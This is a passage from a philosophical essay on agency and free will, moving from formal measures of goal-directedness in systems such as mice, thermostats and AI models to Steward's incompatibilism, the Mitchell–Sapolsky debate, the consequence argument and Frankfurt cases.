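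In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. To predict it, they consider every level of competence that a mouse seeking cheese might have. For each level, they assume the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. The level that fits this mouse best gives a probability of 0.8 to a move towards the cheese. They measure accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does:

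0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives each move a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score zero.

The score is the same whether the cheese is worth one point or a hundred. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so the coin counter scores zero for the goal of making the coin land heads. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this, arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they mention that one could add a minus sign to the score.

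The maximum also rises with the number of choices and options, because more choices provide more evidence that the behaviour isn't random. A mouse that made ten perfect choices could score 6.9, but it wouldn't be ten times as much of an agent as one that made a single perfect choice. This makes the scores of different systems hard to compare.

A more serious problem is that someone has to choose the goal. Suppose the coin counter's display can show any of 101 readings, from 0.00 to 1.00, and we give it the goal of showing the correct share of heads. Only one reading is correct each time, and the counter always shows it, so it scores ln 101, or about 4.6, for a single reading, well above the perfect mouse's 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to cases where nobody knows the goal by taking the best-fitting goal from a chosen class, but a broad enough class will include goals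 like this one.

### A goal for every deterministic system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove how general this problem is. Their theorem is only about a system's externally observable behaviour. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given all earlier inputs and actions. It is deterministic if, at each step, one action has probability 1.

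One test places a policy in a "teleo-environment", which combines an environment with a goal. At each step, the teleo-environment gives the system an input and may also produce a success, which the system doesn't see. The goal is to bring about at least one success. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a better chance of this, and uniquely optimal if every other policy has a worse chance. The theorem is that a policy is deterministic if and only if some teleo-environment makes it uniquely optimal among all policies.

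The blinking light shows how the proof works. Its policy is to be on, then off, then on again, forever. We can construct an environment for it as follows:

- At each step, there is a 3/4 chance of success as long as the light has blinked correctly at every earlier step.
- After any mistake, success is impossible from the next step onwards.

The correctly blinking light has a (1/4)^n probability of never succeeding in n steps. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the light is certain to succeed eventually. A light that wrongly stays on at the second step has only two chances, and succeeds with probability 15/16. Even a light that makes its first mistake at the tenth step has about a one in a million chance of never succeeding. Only the correct light, therefore, succeeds with probability exactly 1. The chance of success at each step doesn't have to be 3/4, but it can't be 0 or 1. If success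 were certain at the first step, nothing the light did afterwards would matter, and many other lights would do equally well.

The same construction works for any deterministic policy, including those that respond to inputs, but not for random ones. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a light starts on or off. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for two other lights, one that always starts on and one that always starts off. At least one of these must do at least as well as the average, so the random light can't be uniquely best. It can still be one of several optimal policies. For example, every policy is optimal in an environment where success never happens.

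The attributed beliefs also update sensibly. A policy that is optimal at one step remains optimal at the next for a revised environment. The revision follows Bayes's rule, with the unusual added requirement that the system assume it has not yet succeeded. Suppose the first step usually brings success and leads to a room where the left-hand door brings a second success. If the first step fails, it leads to an identical-looking room where the right-hand door brings success. The system should choose the right-hand door even if the first room is nine times as likely, because a second success has no value.

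The theorem changes if we restrict the policies a system may use. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit. The exits all look the same, and he can't remember whether he has passed any. He is certain to fail if he always turns off or never does. If he turns off at each exit with probability e, his chance of success is (1 − e) × e, which is highest when e is 1/2. So the uniquely optimal policy without memory is random. A driver with a memory would pass the first exit and take the second.

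A deterministic system can still be described as an agent. When all policies are allowed, only deterministic behaviour can be the one best way to pursue a goal. But if every deterministic system perfectly pursues some goal, having such a goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), a plain-language companion paper, calls this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents from their behaviour.

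Dennett can reply that the light's goal is useless for prediction. Its supposed belief is that it must blink exactly as it does or lose all hope of success, and nobody could state that belief without already knowing how it blinks. McGregor and colleagues agree that such a belief would rarely help to explain anything, and they acknowledge as a limitation that their framework can't yet distinguish better attributions from worse ones. They suspect that the solution involves limits on a system's memory and computing power. But we would have to limit which goals and beliefs an interpreter may attribute, because limiting only the available policies would leave the light with its trivial goal. A policy that beats all others still beats the rest when some are removed.

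### Requiring a simple goal

The most natural limit is to require the goal to be simple. Orseau and colleagues do this to some extent, and their best example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. Describing that part as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing it as an agent takes only a few words, such as "it wants to win at Go". Christian List similarly requires that treating a system as an agent explain its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

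This excludes complicated devices whose only suitable goal is an equally complicated list of what they do. It doesn't clearly exclude the blinking light, because the goal "keep blinking" and the corresponding rule are equally simple. The result is a tie, as it was for the thermostat.

Simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it. Orseau and colleagues discuss giving each description a weight that halves with every extra bit of computer code. But a long enough "device" program can include a general planning method and a goal. Describing any agent as a device then requires only as many extra bits as the planner takes, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour agency. They also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, but this could make everything look like an agent unless they also reduce the weight given to agents. The mathematics doesn't determine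 how large that reduction should be.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a different kind of simplicity. A goal is sparse if it rewards only a few situations, such as reaching a particular balloon. They compare how likely a policy is to result from pursuing a random sparse goal with how likely it is to result from pursuing a random goal of any kind, or from choosing a policy at random. The blinking light's artificial goal is about as far from sparse as possible, since it depends on what the light does at every step.

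Because these probabilities are difficult to calculate, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate them. In 10,000 small artificial worlds, the best clue was whether a policy ever chose to stay where it was, which goal-directed policies did less often. They also trained copies of the language model Llama 2, some on every token of solutions to maths problems and others on only one or ten random tokens of each solution. A classifier could tell these copies apart by their internal activity, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that training leaves detectable traces, but it is weak evidence that the classifier detects goals, because learning from one token in a solution is only loosely similar to pursuing a distant goal.

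### Success in new environments

Another way to avoid trivial goals is to test a system in unfamiliar conditions. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) holds that an AI system has agency to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour to achieve coherent goals across a range of general environments. Some game-playing systems fall short because they adapt only within their own game. Language models can act in far more situations, but Ward notes that they may change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as an irrelevant feature of the prompt.

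We can restrict this test to goals that require different actions in different environments. Without that restriction, the blinking light would do very well, because it achieves the goal of blinking wherever we put it. Warning ships is a goal that qualifies. In thick fog, a light with this goal would have to shine more brightly or sound a horn, so a light that goes on blinking as before shows no sign of having it. The thermostat does a little better than the light, because it keeps the room warm on both mild and cold days and after someone opens a window, though not after someone rewires the heater.

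This seems the most useful repair, because it excludes trivial goals for a good reason. When we say that someone wants something, we expect them to find another way to get it if the first way stops working. Kenton and colleagues' test is a special case, since a rewired heater is one kind of new environment. But no system succeeds everywhere, and even people, who are agents, do badly underwater. Someone still has to decide which environments are a fair test, so agency depends on the range of environments in which a system succeeds as well as on how reliably it succeeds.

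### Looking inside

Observing a device in any number of environments can still leave its goal uncertain. The counter's bet on heads, for example, fitted either a wish to win or a wish to lose. An engineer who reads the counter's program can see that one total rises with each head, that this total raises the number used as the probability of heads, and that the program places the bet with the higher value. This strongly supports the interpretation that the counter expects heads and wants to win. An engineer could also open the blinking light and might find only a timer and a switch, neither of which has anything to do with ships.

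Finding a goal inside a large neural network is much harder. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both MacDermott and colleagues' definition and attempts to detect goals in a model's internal states. A researcher usually doesn't know in advance which goal to look for, and must also say what makes an internal state a goal and not just another cause of behaviour. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes studying how it emerges in simulations with several interacting agents.

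That conclusion is too strong if it means that the measurements are only opinions. Once we have chosen getting cheese as the goal, the mouse's score of 0.19 is a fact about the mouse. The paper is more convincing as a warning that we have to choose the goal first and can't derive it from the measurement. Internal evidence is most useful for deciding between a few definite hypotheses, as with the betting counter.

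### Frames of reference

Choosing a goal is only one of the choices that affect the result. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether any system, including a thermostat, is an agent depends on a frame of reference. It starts from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, but a frame would still be needed if philosophers preferred another definition.

The thermostat makes this plausible. Someone has to decide whether it includes the heater or the people who designed it, and in the causal test, this decision alone changes the answer. Someone also has to decide which changes in the thermostat count as adapting. Turning the heater on changes what the thermostat does, but not its policy.

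The frame can even affect how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. With separate variables for the actor and the critic, their method finds two agents, an actor whose goal is to get a high rating and a critic whose goal is to predict the reward accurately. With fewer and coarser variables, it finds a single agent whose goal is to get the reward, and both descriptions are accurate.

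Agency can depend on a frame and still be real. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves slowly relative to the train and fast relative to the ground, and both speeds are objective. Physics has a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, but no such rule converts a judgment about the thermostat alone into one about the thermostat and its designers. The choice of frame therefore has to depend on the purpose of the question. A technician who wants to know whether the thermostat will cope with a rewired heater should leave the designers out, because they won't be there when the heater is rewired.

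## Whether determinism rules out agency

A fully deterministic system could pass most of these tests, but the philosopher Helen Steward argues that it still would not be an agent. Most incompatibilists think determinism would rule out free will or moral responsibility. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward argues that it would rule out action itself, including dancing, making a decision and even scratching one's head.

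Randolph Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, gives a clear summary of her argument, although he disagrees with it. In numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever an agent acts, it settles some matter at that moment, such as whether its arm goes up.
2. Nothing can settle a matter that is already settled.
3. If determinism is true, every matter has been settled since the beginning of time.
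4. So if determinism is true, nothing ever settles a matter by acting, and there are no agents.

For Steward, a matter is a question that has more than one possible answer until something happens that leaves only one.

The argument holds even if only part of the world is deterministic. Suppose the coins at the two tables are truly random, but the betting machine's program is deterministic. After the last toss, the program and the totals allow only one next move. That move is settled before the machine makes it, so by Steward's standard it is not an action.

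### Two-way powers

Premise 1 depends on Steward's view that acting means using a two-way power, a power either to do something or not to do it. In *Do Animals Have Free Will?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), she contrasts acting with rusting. When oxygen and water meet iron, rust is inevitable. They have the power to rust the iron but no power not to, so they don't act.

Steward thinks people ordinarily see agents as moving themselves, having a point of view, wanting things and controlling a body. In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (2012), she cites evidence from developmental psychology that infants treat agents as a special kind of thing from as early as three months. In her view, people also assume that no desire or decision, however strong, makes an action inevitable. For example, we easily understand how someone can firmly resolve to get up at six and then stay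 in bed.

Many animals are agents on this view, including cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms. Acting on instinct doesn't rule out agency. A bored cat may be unable to stop itself from stalking a mouse, but it can still vary its route, its speed and when it pounces. Similarly, a parent whose children are in a burning house may be incapable of staying outside, but can go in by the front door or the back. So an agent needs the power not to make exactly those movements at exactly that time, but doesn't always need the power to refrain from what it is doing altogether.

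Steward (2013) adds in *Responses* that we usually settle much more than such details, because our reasons seldom favour only one course of action. While writing a reply to a critic, for example, she also had reasons to go for a swim, tidy up and contact her daughter.

In her view, animals are not morally responsible, because they don't understand right and wrong, but plants, vacuum cleaners and computers are not agents at all. A robot vacuum cleaner can go round a chair on either side, but if its program is deterministic, only one side is possible at any given moment.

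### Two ways to settle a matter

Clarke replies that "settle" has more than one meaning. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to knowledgeable people and makes up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. He has then settled what he believes. If determinism is true, conditions in the distant past already guaranteed that he would reach that belief, and in that sense the matter was settled long ago. But it was still unsettled in the first sense until he made up his mind.

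| Premise | If settling means closing a question that the past left open | If settling means being the process through which the outcome comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent settles something by acting | In dispute | True |
| 2. Nothing settles what is already settled | True | True, since nobody can make up a mind that is already made up |
| 3. Under determinism, everything was settled long ago | True | False, since the process has yet to take place |

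The conclusion follows only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout. A compatibilist can therefore reject premise 1 on the first reading and premise 3 on the second. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* argues that human agency can be indeterministic even if physics is deterministic, which gives a reason to question premise 3 on the first reading too.

The second reading needs restricting. If four dominoes stand in a row and someone knocks over the first, the fall of the third settles whether the fourth falls, but no domino is an agent. In *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling* (2013), Sean Clancy proposes that what an agent settles depends on the agent's mental states. Steward improves the proposal before rejecting it. On her version, you settle a question at a given time if the answer depends on your mental states at that time, doesn't depend on anyone's mental states later,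 and can't change afterwards. The betting machine seems to meet these conditions if its forecasts and goal count as mental states. After seven heads and three tails it bets on heads, and it would have bet on tails if the totals had been reversed.

In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, Steward (2014) concedes that "settle at a time" is ambiguous in the way Clarke describes. She answers that our concept of agency involves the first meaning, and that this is an empirical claim psychologists can test. But an experiment could show that people expect agents to be undetermined without showing that being undetermined is essential to agency. People once thought whales were fish, and they didn't conclude that there were no whales when they learned otherwise.

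Steward seems to treat agency in much the same way. She accepts that physicists might one day prove determinism, and says she would then withdraw her claim that agency is essentially undetermined. This is sensible, since it would be absurd to conclude instead that no cat had ever stalked a mouse, but it makes premise 1 look much less secure.

### The disappearing agent

Steward also rejects the compatibilist meaning of "settle" for another reason. Clancy illustrates this with Rufus, a man who wants to save money on petrol but also wants to avoid riding with other people. If these attitudes and his other internal conditions guarantee that he will board the bus, Steward thinks there is nothing left for Rufus himself to do.

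The causal theory of action, which Davidson defended, holds that a movement is an action when beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Critics object that this describes a chain of events inside a person and leaves out the person who acts. Philosophers call this objection the problem of the disappearing agent.

Adding chance to the causal chain doesn't restore the person's role in it. Some libertarians, who believe that we have free will and that it requires indeterminism, also explain free actions through mental events. Runyan describes Derk Pereboom's objection to them, which concerns "torn decisions", where someone's reasons favour two options about equally. If the reasons leave the outcome open and the account includes nothing else, no one seems to decide.

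Roderick Chisholm's remedy was agent causation, in which the agent itself causes something in a way that doesn't reduce to causation by events in the agent. Timothy O'Connor has defended a similar view, on which this kind of causation is fundamental. Agent causation gives the agent a causal role, but it explains very little. It doesn't explain why an agent acts now rather than an hour ago, when the same agent was there. If the agent acts now because it has just learned something, then an event is again part of the cause. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, make the related objection that it is hard to model how Chisholm's agent acts on its experience.

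Agent causation doesn't rule out determinism. The wind can cause ripples on a pond, and Clarke sees no reason why earlier conditions couldn't determine that it does. Steward agrees that things, as well as events, can be causes in a deterministic world.

In her own version of agent causation, a whole animal influences its parts. To type a paragraph, she has to keep her balance, watch the screen, remember English and move eight fingers in the right order. She argues that listing the earlier states of her neurons would only explain one enormous coincidence by another. A better explanation is that the animal as a whole coordinates its parts. This is a good reason to mention the whole animal when explaining what it does. However, such coordination can be deterministic, as when the controller in a washing machine makes the valve, pump and drum work in the right order.

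Causal theorists such as John Bishop reply that the agent hasn't disappeared, because the agent's acting consists in these events. Similarly, a football team can score even if a description of what its eleven players did doesn't mention the team. Steward accepts that an agent's activity consists, in a sense, of events such as neurons firing, but objects that causal theorists can't specify which events count as the agent's own activity.

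Bishop requires that feedback about the movement reach the agent's central processes. Steward imagines an outsider who reads the feedback there and corrects the movement on the agent's behalf. To exclude this case, one would have to say that the agent uses the feedback, and "uses" already describes an action.

This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to define action without mentioning agents, but a compatibilist doesn't have to do that. In *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013), Karin Boxer accepts Steward's case against the causal theory but rejects her incompatibilism. Boxer holds that you control your body if you can move it when you try to, and that a successful attempt is itself the action. Steward asks whether earlier events could determine the attempt. Boxer can't reply that we control our attempts by trying to try, but she can say that an attempt with earlier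 causes is still an attempt.

Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, also thinks that Steward needs a stronger case. According to Steward, Beebee's central objection is that earlier conditions might, given the laws of nature, guarantee an action without being its complete causal explanation. If so, Rufus could play a part in causing himself to board the bus even if his boarding it was inevitable.

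### Mitchell and Sapolsky

Even if Steward's argument succeeded, it would threaten living agents only if determinism were true of them. Steward and Law discuss the evidence in an interview, *Free Will*. Steward accepts that the laws of physics apply to her, but thinks they limit what she does without determining it. She borrows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's example of a banknote released in St Mark's Square. Nobody can say exactly where it will land, even knowing the speed and direction of the wind. This is weak evidence against determinism, because deterministic systems can be just as hard to predict.

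Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, make a stronger case from physics. They argue that a particle's position and momentum are never both exact, so the world has no precise state from which a single future could follow. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they affect large objects. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, gives the example of simulations in which the paths of three black holes can depend on details smaller than the Planck length, which he takes to be the smallest possible division of space.

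Potter and his co-authors therefore think that many futures are physically possible all the time, and they reject the common picture of a brain that is deterministic until a random quantum event interferes. For them, the difficult question is how an organism prevents most of these futures and does what it wants. But the uncertainty principle doesn't refute determinism on its own, since Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics is deterministic and gives every particle an exact position.

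The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell applies this view to decisions in *Undetermined* (2025), a reply to *Determined* (2023) by Robert Sapolsky, also a neuroscientist. Sapolsky concludes that humans have "no shred of agency". By Mitchell's account, Sapolsky accepts that quantum events are random but thinks they cancel out long before they could affect behaviour. Sapolsky holds that our genes, early development and past experience shape our brains so completely that each situation can lead to only one decision.

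Mitchell answers that the evidence shows many undisputed influences on behaviour, but doesn't show that together they leave only one possible outcome. He adds that neurons are noisy, so if a person's decisions were fixed, something at a higher level, such as the person's beliefs and goals, would have to control the noise. Sapolsky would then be relying on a kind of mental causation that he otherwise seems to reject.

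Mitchell also compares a decision to a judge's sentence. The judge has to weigh laws and precedents in the case at hand, because they don't produce a sentence automatically. He argues that a brain likewise couldn't store in advance how much every consideration should count in every possible situation. It has to work this out as it goes, with limited time and energy, and sometimes several options look equally good. Mitchell regards this work as the person making the decision.

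Mitchell is right that a brain can't hold a ready-made answer to everything, but a fixed procedure can still work out new answers. For each new text, a language model calculates how much each earlier word should matter, and it can do so deterministically. Mitchell also says that thinking could be deterministic only if the physical processes underneath it were completely deterministic, but computers are a counterexample. Their components are slightly noisy, but engineers design the circuits so that small disturbances don't affect their output, and the same program normally gives the same result from the same input. Whether brains suppress noise this well is an empirical question, and Mitchell has good reason to doubt it.

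Sapolsky and Mitchell also disagree about how people come to be the way they are. Sapolsky holds that nobody chose the influences that formed them, so nobody is responsible for the result. Mitchell replies that people can deliberately learn self-control and change their habits, and that Sapolsky's argument is circular because it assumes that no earlier choice was free either. This dispute is mostly about responsibility, and the claim that people have "no shred of agency" is much stronger than the claim that they aren't responsible. Mitchell reports that Sapolsky seems to accept that people act for their own reasons, which is agency on most definitions, even if each decision was inevitable.

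### A formal model of self-determination

Ohmura and colleagues try to state mathematically how an agent could start its own actions without breaking physical laws. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent itself determines what it does. They think discussions of free will and morality usually assume the fourth.

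The model relies on supervenience. A higher-level feature supervenes on a lower level if it can change only when something at the lower level changes. For example, which of two rooms is warmer supervenes on their temperatures, so it can't change first and then cause the temperatures to change. But suppose a heating system sometimes aims to make the bedroom the warmer room and sometimes the kitchen. The temperatures alone don't determine its current aim, so the aim can change first, and feedback then changes the temperatures to match.

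Ohmura and colleagues combine several higher-level features in a similar way. An index selects the combination, and because the index doesn't supervene on the lower level, it can follow laws of its own. They assume that a cause must come before its effect, whereas Steward thinks an animal influences its parts at the same time as they move. They also assume that the higher-level laws play the role of the "I", which changes beliefs and desires in response to experience.

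Under these assumptions, a timer could still change the heating system's aim every evening. The aim would then be independent of the two temperatures but would depend on another physical part of the house. If the timer also follows a fixed rule, the whole system is deterministic. The model may therefore describe a useful kind of self-control, but it lacks the openness Steward requires, and one can still ask why the laws that govern the index should count as the agent.

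### What a random element adds

If determinism is what prevents the betting machine from being an agent, a truly random component ought to help. Suppose that after seven heads and three tails the machine makes the better bet with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.1. Its average winnings are then

0.9 × 1/3 − 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.27 dollars

instead of 0.33. More than one bet is now possible, but the machine is worse at getting what it wants. This fits McGregor and colleagues' theorem that only deterministic behaviour can be the one best way to pursue a goal.

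Chance does less harm when the options are equally good. After five heads and five tails, the machine would do just as well picking a side at random as following a rule to choose heads in every tie. We could also give it a random delay of up to a second before each bet. When it would bet would then remain open until it acted, much like the moment when the cat pounces. It would be strange if adding this delay were enough to make the machine an agent.

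This is a version of the luck objection, which says that if an agent in exactly the same state could have done either of two things, it is a matter of luck which one it does. The refund program that sometimes pays and sometimes refuses raised the same problem. Goff makes a related argument against Mitchell in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?* Suppose physics gives a 90 percent chance that Goff will water Susan, his Madagascan dragon tree. He argues that a fixed probability constrains him no less than determinism would, so whether he waters her is still not entirely up to him.

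An incompatibilist can answer that the random component is a poor test, because it is only another part of the machine. Steward wants the whole animal to settle what happens, and she could agree that when a random part produces an outcome, the machine has not settled anything. She also says that an agent needs only the power to refrain. Someone with excellent reasons to accept a job can be an agent even if there is no chance she would turn it down for no reason, as long as she could have held off deciding at that moment. But the objection applies to refraining too. If two cats are exactly alike until one pounces and the other waits, nothing about either cat beforehand explains the difference. *Freedom and Unpredictability* (2013) finds Steward's response to this challenge not fully convincing.

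Potter and Mitchell argue that an organism can have several physically possible options and still control which one it takes, because its organisation limits what the noise in its parts can do. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, an October 2025 commentary on their work, replies that this control comes from limiting indeterminism, so the indeterminism itself can't make a choice more up to the agent.

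The commentary seems right about control, but that doesn't refute Steward. Something can be necessary for agency without adding control, just as oxygen is necessary for a fire but won't light one. Steward still needs a separate reason to believe that agency requires an open future. She can't appeal to premise 1, because that is the premise her critics reject.

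## What free will requires beyond agency

Even if Steward is wrong and agents can exist in a deterministic world, they might not have free will. Some people seem to lack it for reasons that have nothing to do with physics. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) compares two drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. One hates being addicted and tries everything he can think of to resist. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may want the drug and also want to avoid it, and he may plan carefully how to get it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on and never asks himself which he would prefer.

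Frankfurt's unwilling addict and wanton addict are both agents, since they have beliefs and goals and act on them. The unwilling addict sides with his desire not to take the drug but can't act on it. The wanton doesn't side with either desire, so he can neither win nor lose the struggle between them. Frankfurt also counts animals and very young children as wantons.

P. F. Strawson also discussed young children in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He approached free will through the "reactive attitudes", such as gratitude and resentment, that we have towards people we hold responsible. Parents can't fully adopt these attitudes towards a small child, though they don't treat the child merely as a problem to manage, and they adopt them more fully as the child grows up. Strawson thought it would be grotesque to explain this change by saying that the child's behaviour gradually becomes less determined.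 If he was right, a four-year-old lacks something other than indeterminism, such as self-control or an understanding of why hitting people is wrong.

Free will seems to require alternatives when we consider the unwilling addict, and a more complex mind when we consider the wanton and the child. Of the two, determinism threatens alternatives more directly.

### The consequence argument

The best-known argument that determinism leaves us no alternatives comes from Peter van Inwagen. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and from events before we were born. Neither is up to us, so it seems our actions aren't up to us either.

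Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, sets out the formal version. It uses an operator N, where Np means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Two rules govern the operator:

- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- Beta: if Np and N(p → q), then Nq.

Beta seems very plausible at first. For example, if nobody had a choice about whether the volcano erupted, and nobody had a choice about whether ash would fall on the village if it erupted, then nobody had a choice about the ash falling there.

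Suppose that Kurt steals John's lunch, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020). Let P be the statement that he steals it, P₀ a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, and L the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the argument runs:

1. Necessarily, (P₀ and L) → P, by the definition of determinism.
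2. Necessarily, P₀ → (L → P), which is the same claim rearranged.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. N(P₀), because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N(L), because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. N(P), from 5 and 6 by Beta.

So nobody, including Kurt, ever had a choice about the theft. Because P could be any true statement, the argument would show that nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

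### An untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta can fail. Suppose Sally could toss a fair coin but doesn't. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin is not tossed". Sally can't make p false, because she can't ensure that the coin lands heads. She can't make "p → q" false either, because the coin would have to land tails, and she can't ensure that. Both of Beta's premises are therefore true, but its conclusion that she has no choice about q is false, because she can toss the coin.

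The counterexample depends on reading "no choice" to mean that nobody can act so that p *would* be false. Van Inwagen replied by redefining Np to mean that nobody can act so that p even *might* be false. If Sally tossed the coin, it might land heads, so Np is no longer true and the counterexample fails. The disadvantage is that the new reading strengthens both premises, and Gustafsson proves that only one needs strengthening. In the version he prefers, the premises are that nobody can act so that the past *might* have been different and that nobody can act so that the laws *would* be different.

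Beta may not need this repair. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) shows that the rule is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of "if" sentences. On that theory, either the coin would land heads if Sally tossed it, in which case she can act so that p is false, or it would not, in which case she can act so that "p → q" is false. Either way, one of the two supposed truths is false. Some version of the argument is therefore almost certainly valid, so a compatibilist does better to attack a premise.

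### Breaking a law

David Lewis disputed the premise about the laws. In a deterministic world, if Kurt had left the lunch alone, either the whole past or the laws would have been different. Lewis thought the past would have been the same until shortly before the decision, when a small "miracle" would have occurred, such as a few neurons firing that did not in fact fire. It would be a miracle only by our actual laws.

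Lewis then distinguished two abilities. In the weak sense, Kurt is able to do something such that, if he did it, a law would have been broken. In the strong sense, he would be able to do something that itself broke a law or caused one to be broken, such as throwing a stone faster than light. Lewis agreed that nobody has the strong ability but argued that Kurt needs only the weak one, because the miracle would be over before he acted.

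Gustafsson objects that the past seems fixed because it is past, not because it is remote. If so, the last instant before the act is as fixed as the age of the dinosaurs. The miracle would then have to happen in the act itself, which would give Kurt the strong ability after all. Nothing about Kurt beforehand would explain why he left the lunch alone, so his restraint would also look like luck.

Lewis has a reasonable answer to part of this. When we imagine Kurt leaving the lunch, we naturally imagine him having a second thought a moment earlier, and we don't keep every neuron as it actually was until his hand moves. Gustafsson accepts this as an account of what would have happened, but denies that it shows Kurt was able to make that happen. The disagreement is about what ability requires. Incompatibilists think a person is able to do something only if they can do it given exactly the past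 they have, and compatibilists think this requirement is too strict.

### What "could have done otherwise" means

In an older compatibilist proposal, "Kurt could have done otherwise" means that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. This can be true in a deterministic world, just as it can be true that a lamp would have come on if someone had pressed the switch. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace this analysis to Hume and report that many philosophers accepted it until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it in the 1960s.

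On the conditional analysis, a person can do something when he would do it if he chose to. An obvious objection is that he might be unable to choose to do it, and therefore unable to do it. Aune (1967), in *Hypotheticals and 'Can'*, replied that this objection assumes what it has to prove, since anyone who accepts the analysis will deny that a person who meets its condition could be unable to act. Aune compared the objection to refuting the definition of "brother" as "male sibling" by simply supposing that some male sibling isn't a brother.

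Lehrer answered with an example in which someone offers him a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he can't take one. I think the analysis clearly gives the wrong answer here.

The analysis is also too easy for machines to satisfy. A chess program that moved its queen would have castled if it had chosen to, so by this standard it could have done otherwise. That may be a useful description of the program, but this kind of ability does not obviously make anyone responsible.

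Compatibilists have offered several repairs. Schlosser's *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended* gives a conditional account of the ability to choose as well as the ability to act. Lewis left an outline of another account when he died in 2001. *Nihil Obstat*, by Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, explains his proposal that someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to doing it, where an obstacle is something that would robustly prevent it. Lehrer's aversion looks like an obstacle in this sense. The fact that an earlier state of the world led Kurt to steal does not seem to be one, because a slightly different state would have left him free to walk away.

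Other compatibilists appeal to general abilities, which a person keeps when not using them. A French speaker who sits in silence all evening can still speak French, whether or not determinism is true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man stranded in the wilderness who knows how to drive but has no car. He has the general ability to drive, yet nobody would blame him for failing to drive for help. Responsibility seems to require more than a general ability but less than the power to act differently given exactly the same past, and philosophers have found it very difficult to say what that is.

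### Whether responsibility needs alternatives

The ability to do otherwise matters for free will because most philosophers once accepted the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. One awkward case is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said, when refusing to recant, that he could do no other. His admirers don't think less of him for it. Defenders of the principle usually answer that Luther's conscience came partly from earlier choices in which he did have alternatives. Defenders could not give this answer about a system whose designers had fixed its character from the start.

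In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In John Martin Fischer's version of the argument, a neurosurgeon named Black secretly puts a device into Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign of deciding to vote for the Democrat, the device will make him decide to vote for the Republican. But Jones decides on his own to vote for the Republican, so the device does nothing. He could not have voted otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the device.

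Frankfurt argues that a circumstance can make an action unavoidable without bringing it about. When we excuse someone who acted under a threat, it is because the threat made him act. If he had already decided to do the same thing and ignored the threat, the threat would not excuse him.

One reply is that Jones does have an alternative to voting for the Republican on his own, because the device could have made him do it. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they matter. If the device had taken over, it would have controlled Jones, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled could make him responsible.

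A more serious reply poses a dilemma about the sign that the device detects. If the sign guarantees how Jones will decide, his decision is determined, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that he is responsible for it. If the sign doesn't guarantee his decision, Jones could still have decided to vote for the Democrat after showing the sign of a Republican vote, so he had a real alternative.

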